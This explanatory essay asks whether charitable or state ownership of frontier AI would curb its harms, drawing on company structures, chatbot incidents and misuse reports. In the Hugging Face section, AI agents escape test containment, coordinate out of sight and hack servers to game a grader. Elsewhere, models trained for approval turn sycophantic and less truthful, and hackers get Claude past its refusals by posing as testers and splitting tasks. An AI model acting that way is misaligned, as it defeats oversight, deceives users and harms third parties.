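# Would non-profit or state ownership of powerful AI reduce its misuse?

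## What does owning an AI system mean, and who owns the leading ones?

Private companies own almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company. Their main rivals are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Most of these companies sell access to their models, either as a chatbot or as a component for other businesses' products. Governments also buy access, some of it for intelligence and military work.

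Critics of private ownership argue that AI does harm mainly because profit-seeking companies own it, and that a charity or a government would run it more safely. Their opponents answer that the worst misuse comes from criminals, rivalry between developers or states themselves, and that a new owner would leave those dangers in place or add to them. The dispute became a political issue in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic and the US Department of War clashed over how the military could use Claude. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that by June President Trump had expressed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill on public ownership. In November,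 Anthropic listed on the stock market and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

### Money, decisions and access

In everyday speech, the owner is whoever holds the shares. Economists who study contracts define the owner more narrowly as whoever holds residual control, the right to decide whatever contracts and laws have not settled. Somebody must have this right because no contract or statute can cover every situation. A lease, for example, sets out the rent and who repairs the roof, but the landlord decides whether to knock the building down. With frontier AI, the unsettled questions are often the largest ones, such as whether to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in other people's software.

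The definition is useful here because different people receive an AI company's money, make its decisions and use its model, while in a small business these roles usually go together.

Anthropic is the clearest case. Amazon holds 14.6 percent of its stock and Google 13.4 percent, by Zinner's account of the final prospectus, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. Their stock belongs to a class with a full claim on profits and almost no votes. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that has 50.1 percent of the general vote and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document the company filed before listing. The founders own ordinary shares too, so they also have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits,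 according to Anthropic. Members of the public who bought stock in November have a claim on the profits but "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to a line of the filing quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI also separates financial ownership from control. After its reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the company and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. But the Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and Microsoft has no such right.

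Owning shares is also only one way to make money from an AI company. Bishop reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. This is revenue, not profit, but Microsoft would keep receiving it even if it sold all its shares. Similarly, several of Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when the company can draw financing and what happens if it misses the rent, though Zinner points out that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

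Access to an AI system is separate from ownership of its developer. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The US National Security Agency owns no part of Anthropic but has reportedly used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Access is widest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the files once they are published, and each person who runs a copy controls what it does. Changing who owns the developer would therefore not affect models already published this way.

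### The legal forms

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and receive the profits. Many technology companies have issued dual-class stock, which lets founders sell most of the shares and keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

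A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law does not rank the three. Under Delaware law, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, so a person harmed by the product cannot.

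A non-profit has no shareholders and may not pay its surplus to those who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. It can still charge for its services, pay large salaries and own a profitable company. State attorneys general enforce the rules on non-profits, and private enforcement is harder. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's central claims that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable founding because he had sued too late, without deciding whether they were true. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Murray and Andhov (2026) take the case as a sign that private individuals can do little to hold a non-profit to its rules.

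A state can own an AI system in several ways. A state agency, such as the National Security Agency, is part of the government itself. It is publicly funded and takes orders from the executive, within limits set by the legislature and the courts. A state-owned company has its own accounts and managers, but the government holds the shares and appoints its leaders. China's large central enterprises are state-owned companies, and the state body that supervises them has been pressing them to build more computing capacity for AI.

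The lightest form of state ownership is a government shareholding in a private company. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Kalash notes reports that India might take a small one in Sarvam AI, an Indian developer. Kalash would keep such stakes passive, in a separate public fund with capped or suspended votes, because a government that is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator has a reason to be lenient with it. But a passive stake gives the public only a share of the financial returns and leaves all decisions about the model with the company, so it could reduce misuse only indirectly.

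### Who owns the leading developers

| Developer | Legal form | Who has a claim on the profits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit; not yet listed | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia, employees and other investors | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; listed | Founders, employees, Amazon, Google, other suppliers and investors, public shareholders | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors of seven; founders control the vote for the other three |
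| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's board; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Its shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with over half the votes |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |
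| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Private or quasi-private companies; Alibaba is listed | Founders and investors | Their managements, under close state direction |

The OpenAI row needs the most care because its percentages date from October 2025 and the company has since sold more shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the money came in. A holder of 26 percent who bought nothing in that round would have been left with 22 to 23 percent. SoftBank put its own holding at about 13 percent in October, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and its latest round reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Even a shrinking share of OpenAI is worth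 a great deal. The Foundation's was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The extent of the Foundation's actual control over OpenAI is disputed. It has wide formal powers. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has pressed OpenAI to keep to its charitable mission, confirms that the non-profit can halt the release of a model. But when the structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Murray and Andhov conclude that the Foundation controls the company "in form", but that OpenAI is in practice a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

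A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's trust, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The founders' power is also limited, because their special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it.

Meta's arrangement is simpler. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes with less than 15 percent of the shares, a gap that the reporter Cory Weinberg compares with Musk's at SpaceX. This complicates the case against profit-seeking owners, because if outside shareholders cannot outvote the founder, their desire for returns cannot by itself explain what the company does. Founders still face pressure for revenue, since they own shares too and need investors to fund the next computing centre. But they have more freedom to resist that pressure than one might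 expect in a company, and a handful of people decide how to use it.

### Soft nationalization

No state owns any of the leading American AI developers. But governments are gaining more control over these private companies without fully owning them, which is usually called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review describes it as a process that escalates in stages, with outright seizure only at the last stage.

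The mildest measures give the government information. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for developers to give federal agencies access to a model for 30 days before release. The order did not require companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

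Further along, the government starts to grant or withhold permission for a training run, a release, or a class of customer. The United States came close to this in the same month, when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic, which had judged the model ready for release, maintained that the problem was limited. Although no shares changed hands, the government temporarily controlled access to the model, and that control is what defines an owner. Amazon, a shareholder without votes, also appears to have played a part. Its cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the problem, so Amazon had more influence over the release as a supplier than it could have had as a shareholder.

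Integration goes further than permission. An integrated laboratory does classified development, depends on defence contracts and gives the state first call on its computing power. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War concerned this kind of relationship. Anthropic had already placed Claude in classified systems on condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department objected to a supplier being able to veto lawful uses.

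A government can seize control of a company without buying every share. In 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their stock. The Cairo Review does not expect such an abrupt takeover in AI without a crisis, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a military confrontation.

China's government can steer an AI developer through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels, so it has less need to take the company over. A blunt takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the company valuable. The Chinese row of the table understates the state's role, because the state holds much of the residual control over these companies even though they are private.

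### Four routes to harm

Whether a new owner would help depends on how the harm comes about, and there are four routes to consider.

Commercial harm results from what a developer chooses to build, sell or release to make money. For example, a company might tune its chatbot to flatter users so that they keep their subscriptions, and a user in the middle of a breakdown might then hear that his delusions are insights. By Murray and Andhov's count, OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, including consumer-protection claims and a wrongful-death suit, though lawsuits are only allegations. The case for changing ownership is most direct for this kind of harm because the owner's motive is part of the cause.

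Misuse by users is harm that outsiders, such as criminals or spies, do with a model that someone else owns. For example, a thief might get around a chatbot's safeguards and have it write code that locks up a hospital's computers. The developer does not want this and may lose money because of it. Fear of this kind of misuse was behind the restriction on Fable 5. Preventing it depends mostly on how good the safeguards are and how well the developer protects the model's files from theft.

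Misuse by the owner is harm done by whoever controls the model. An interior ministry could use a model to search a whole population's private messages and list the government's critics. A small group inside a company might also use an unreleased model to gain power over everyone else. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that AI should not be under the control of a handful of companies or governments. He runs one of those companies, which is a reason to read his argument with some care but does not make it wrong.

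Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may get there first. For example, a laboratory that had planned three months of tests might release its system after two because a competitor will launch the following week. Mowshowitz sees this pressure in Anthropic's filing. On his reading, the company will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Much of the damage from race pressure comes through the other routes, since a hurried release leaves more holes for criminals to find. The pressure does not depend on profit, because a charity that thinks its rivals are reckless also has a reason to hurry, as does a government that fears another government.

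## How much of the harm done by AI products comes from the pursuit of profit?

Nobody has counted the harms of AI products by cause, so the share that comes from the pursuit of profit is unknown. In some well-documented cases, a company put usage ahead of its own staff's warnings, but in at least one serious incident nobody stood to earn anything. These cases suggest that the pursuit of profit causes much of the harm from consumer chatbots, and much less of the harm from AI agents that escape their developers' control.

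### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the broadest argument against profit-seeking owners in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. In AI research, "alignment" means making a system behave as people intend. They argue that this is also an economic task, because a developer can hardly align a system with human wellbeing while the economy rewards something else. They list the incentives behind AI development as "competition, profit, speed" and consider all three at odds with safety.

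The pursuit of profit could lead even managers who care about safety to sell a harmful product, through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. A chatbot company usually earns more when people use its product more. If the product harms some of them, the users, their families and the public bear most of the consequences. El and Zou (2025) note in *Moloch's Bargain* that the company may have to pay only if a court finds it liable. A company that holds back for safety risks losing customers to one that doesn't. The company also has the best data on how its product affects people, and a good reason not to publish it.

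O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the core laboratories into non-profits with a social purpose and collective ownership. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development, or for an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together.

This argument is not based on a study of cases, though. Of the three incentives, only profit depends on who keeps the money, because non-profits also face pressure to race. O'Neill and colleagues object more deeply to economic growth as a goal. Most governments want growth, so this objection would also apply to a nationalised laboratory ordered to raise GDP. To support nationalisation, they quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who finds it "insane" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. His point is about the stakes and would apply equally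 to a start-up that made no money.

Testing the thesis requires looking inside the companies for decisions in which managers knowingly accepted a risk for the sake of usage or revenue.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users and tell them what they wanted to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

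The fault came from OpenAI's training process, which scores the model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like agreement, so the new signal probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

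*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the commercial background to the update. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers made many versions of the update and tested the best few on a sample of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it prolonged conversations and praised users too much.

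OpenAI agrees that it launched the model because trial users liked it, even though some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off. But OpenAI does not mention revenue, and it offers a less damning explanation, that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Both explanations could be right. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

The aftermath is mixed evidence for the profit thesis. User complaints led OpenAI to decide within two days to withdraw HH, which the testers had not managed to stop. But the company went back to a March version that Altman also considered too sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August it introduced GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning employees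 of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and telling them that the safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This message is stronger evidence for the profit thesis than the April release, because a manager explicitly linked a safer product to weaker usage and treated that as an emergency.

The resulting harm is harder to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. A more likely cause is the chatbot's broader tendency to agree with vulnerable people and keep them talking. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most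 had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since unhappy people may also talk to chatbots more. Still, it is a bad sign when a company is trying to increase use and its heaviest users have worse outcomes.

In 2020, some OpenAI staff worried about Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology and whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, when it faced much more competition, OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

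### Meta's chatbots and minors

Meta's case is better documented. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages setting out for Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to do. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to Dawn's version of the report, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages on children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

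A permissive rule could come from carelessness as easily as from greed. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) gives evidence of a commercial motive. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them recalled Zuckerberg scolding product managers for moving too cautiously and complaining that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

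Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused. A chatbot called Big sis Billie flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city, and died three days later. Meta had created this chatbot itself, although users create most of the chatbots on its platforms.

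More evidence came out in January 2026, when a court released internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to chatbots that would play underage romantic partners for adults. That March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" but the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted its companions to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking and points out that the same papers show Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The papers the state cited include nothing Zuckerberg wrote. In January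 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version ready.

If the messages are accurate, senior people knew about the risk and overrode the staff who raised it. Their reasons are less certain. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to present the policy in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship". Holding users' attention is an obvious possible motive, but Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so his own opinions about speech could have been enough to decide the policy.

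New Mexico has since won its case against Meta, which included claims about features built to maximise engagement. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total award at $942 million. A jury imposed $375 million of this as a penalty for 75,000 violations of consumer law, and the judge added $567 million to address young people's mental health. The department's summary of the verdicts covers the design of social-media platforms, including recommendation algorithms that led children to harmful material, so it supports the profit thesis for chatbots only by analogy.

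### Companions, sexualised images and advertisements

The evidence of a profit motive is weaker for Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to artificial characters, because it consists of allegations rather than internal messages like Meta's. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company, alleging that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused his suicide. The company told Horwitz that it has safeguards for children and prominently informs users that its characters are not real people. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits against the company over bots that are allegedly "addictive-by-design". If that claim is true, the link to revenue is direct, because a companion app mainly sells time with the companion.

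In January 2026 people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. This was partly misuse by the users who asked for the images, but the company had chosen to offer an image editor with weak limits. As complaints grew, it first restricted the tool on X to paying subscribers. Payment details make abusers easier to identify, but the restriction also meant that the company was charging for the feature users had misused. It is unclear whether revenue explains the original choice, because Musk personally favours a less restricted chatbot and also promotes Grok as less restricted than its rivals.

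Advertising could tie revenue more closely to harm. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to keep people using a chatbot is to prey on their desire "to be seen, to be validated". Social-media companies have long encouraged more use in order to sell more advertisements. OpenAI began to test advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers, but that promise does not address Lee's worry about how long people are kept chatting. Longer chats by a subscriber on a flat fee raise the company's computing costs, whereas longer chats with advertisements bring in money. This harm is predicted from incentives and has not yet been documented, unlike the harms at OpenAI and Meta.

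### Training models to win

El and Zou at Stanford tested whether competing for an audience makes a model less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each item, a model wrote two versions. An audience of 20 simulated people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a different personality, then chose between them. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model to produce more texts like the winners. In the other, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The researchers told the models to remain truthful, but the training rewarded only popularity.

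Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new items. A model that had not improved would win 50 percent of the contests. GPT-4o also checked the texts for false claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% of texts | 2.6% of texts |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
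| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Bad behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In one sales example, the untrained model did not mention the material of a watch case, while the trained one called it "silicone", which was not in the product description.

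The increases are mostly small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in El and Zou's abstract, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, reflects an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Some of the false claims are also minor. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the news article had reported at least 78. The link between success and false claims is also weak. Qwen hardly got better at selling but misrepresented products more often, while Llama won over more readers with less disinformation. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales texts to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which shows that the texts were more persuasive but not that false claims were the reason.

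The election results matter most for the question of ownership, because candidates want votes rather than profits, and both models still made about a quarter more false claims after training to win votes. No money changed hands in the sales task either, since the training used only the audience's preferences. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer trains a model for approval, whatever its reason. Profit is a common reason, and OpenAI trained a real product in a similar way when it used a thumbs-up signal. But a governing party that wants votes also has a reason, as does a charity that has to show donors how popular its chatbot is.

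### What company laboratories leave unstudied

Profit could also do harm by steering research away from awkward subjects. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). With an AI model's help, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

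Only 4 percent of the company papers, or 67 after dividing the credit for joint work, covered these subjects. Eight were about misinformation, compared with 53 from universities. Six were about effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion, and none of those covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and researchers' belief that the gravest dangers come from future models acting on their own.

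The universities did little better, even though they do not sell chatbots. Only 217 of their papers, or 6 percent, dealt with the same risky areas. They had 16 papers on behaviour and, again, none on addiction or relationships. Companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for universities. Profit alone therefore cannot explain the gap. Strauss and colleagues would reply that outsiders cannot study these effects well because the companies keep the records of how people use their products. This is a fair point, and it makes commercial secrecy partly responsible for what the universities leave out.

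The companies' choice of safety topics is better evidence of commercial influence than their total number of papers. They published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. The universities published 28, despite publishing more than twice as many papers overall. Inaccurate answers put customers off, so one would expect a business to work on accuracy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found something similar in 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The most common topic, at 39 percent, was making better use of human feedback, which makes a model more useful as well as safer. None of the papers was specifically about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study them.

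Both counts leave out unpublished work. OpenAI, for example, was already studying emotional reliance when it released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, but had not yet made this research part of its pre-launch checks. A company can therefore study a risk without letting the findings delay a product.

### A break-in with nothing to sell

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. The model most responsible was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly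 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Semafor quotes OpenAI's early description of an agent that had become "hyperfocused" on maximising its score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. The company's training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they believed that the grading system would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

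Profit may still have played an indirect part. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, which the company repaired before restarting the tests within days. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. A developer in less of a hurry might have investigated more thoroughly before restarting. The incident also involved AI systems interacting with one another, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers two years earlier. California, which has sued OpenAI over the break-in, blames inadequate safeguards.

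But a government laboratory would also have reasons to hurry, and it would run much the same tests if it wanted to know what a model could do to an enemy's network. Axios reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked real systems during testing. These developers are all private companies, so we cannot tell from their record whether a public laboratory would have contained its agents better.

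The break-in more closely fits another part of the argument, a warning against systems that push a single objective to the extreme, as the agents at Hugging Face did. O'Neill and colleagues want developers to build AI that aims for enough instead of the maximum. But a charity or a ministry could also train its models to maximize a score, so this remedy concerns how a developer trains its models more than who owns the developer.

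### An owner that could not keep the money

If the non-distribution constraint had bound the owner of each of these systems, the people in charge would have had less to gain personally from a popular product. They would still have needed income, because frontier AI is extremely expensive to build and run, and a non-profit that depends on subscriptions has to keep its subscribers. A non-profit already had formal control of OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released the flattering update. An owner with a secure budget, such as a well-funded state agency, would be under less pressure to retain users than an owner that was only barred from distributing profits.

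Meta's rules on minors are the most likely to have been different under non-profit or state ownership. Meta's safety staff objected to them, parental controls were an obvious precaution, and employees attribute the policies to the company's interest in engagement. A charity or public agency without an advertising business would have had little reason to let a chatbot flirt with a 13-year-old. The same is true of Character.AI, if the allegations about addictive design are true. It is less clear that different ownership would have helped with Grok, because the new owner would have had to want stricter limits than Musk did.

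The pursuit of profit seems to explain ChatGPT's October drive for 5 percent more daily users better than it explains the April update. Any developer that trained its model on users' approval and didn't test for sycophancy could have released the April update by mistake, and a non-profit might have made the same choices. The October target is harder to imagine without competitors and investors. A state agency that justified its budget by the number of people it served might set a similar target, but it would have less to lose by missing it.

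The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have happened under any owner that ran the same tests on the same models. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to train its agents differently or contain them better, and a rule about how it uses its profits would not have made it do either.

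## Would a different owner stop criminals and spies from misusing a model?

People who use AI models for fraud, hacking or spying rarely own them and have little reason to care who does. A new owner could reduce this misuse only by working harder than the old one to stop it. That work would cost some non-profit and state owners less than it costs a company. But charities, universities and public bodies have often published their models for anyone to download, which gives up most of an owner's means of stopping misuse.

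### Who misuses models, and for what

Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own threat reports, which describe accounts they caught and banned. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into the computers of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

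The group's members chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers claimed to be security professionals testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned their accounts over ten days. Claude's errors also hindered the hackers, because it sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

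The best counts come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network, which was the strongest sign of a dangerous user. The share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise.

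Hacking is only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also includes propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and risky biological research. OpenAI has found a similar mixture. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) probably originated in China, and others came from Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran. The scams in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include a fake dating agency and fake law firms that offered to recover the losses of people who had already been defrauded. The cases vary widely in scale:

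| Who used the model | For what | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers with apparent links to the Russian state | Spying on governments and drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | More than 20 organisations targeted | Anthropic |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stealing data for extortion | Data from about 200 organisations, taken through one software supplier | Anthropic |
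| An app studio in China | Dating apps with artificial people posing as real ones | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks | Anthropic |
| A scam network, probably in Cambodia | A fake dating agency for Indonesian men | Probably hundreds of victims a month | OpenAI |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented political news | At least 1,500 headlines, using 29 accounts | Anthropic |
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test firing, which apparently failed | Anthropic |

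These reports show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common each kind is, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases and a developer sees little of what people do with other companies' models. China's prominence in the reports is also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so even an ordinary user in China breaks their rules, and both companies compete with Chinese developers.

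Even so, spies, police officers and state propagandists appear in cases of misuse often enough to weaken the idea that misuse comes mainly from the pursuit of profit. They were not trying to make money for the developer or, in most cases, for themselves, so a different owner would not change their motives.

### What an owner's effort achieves

An owner that works hard to prevent misuse can make its own model much less useful to people who would misuse it. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wanted to train its own model on a leading American model's answers to hacking problems, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried Claude Fable first but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

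In a similar case, a researcher was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm, but such work could produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Filters on the company's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

But blocked users often go elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not operate. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. If a charity or government took over one developer and tightened its safeguards, some misuse would probably move to whichever capable model had the weakest safeguards. To prevent that, the new owner would need to control the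 other developers too, or a law would have to bind them all.

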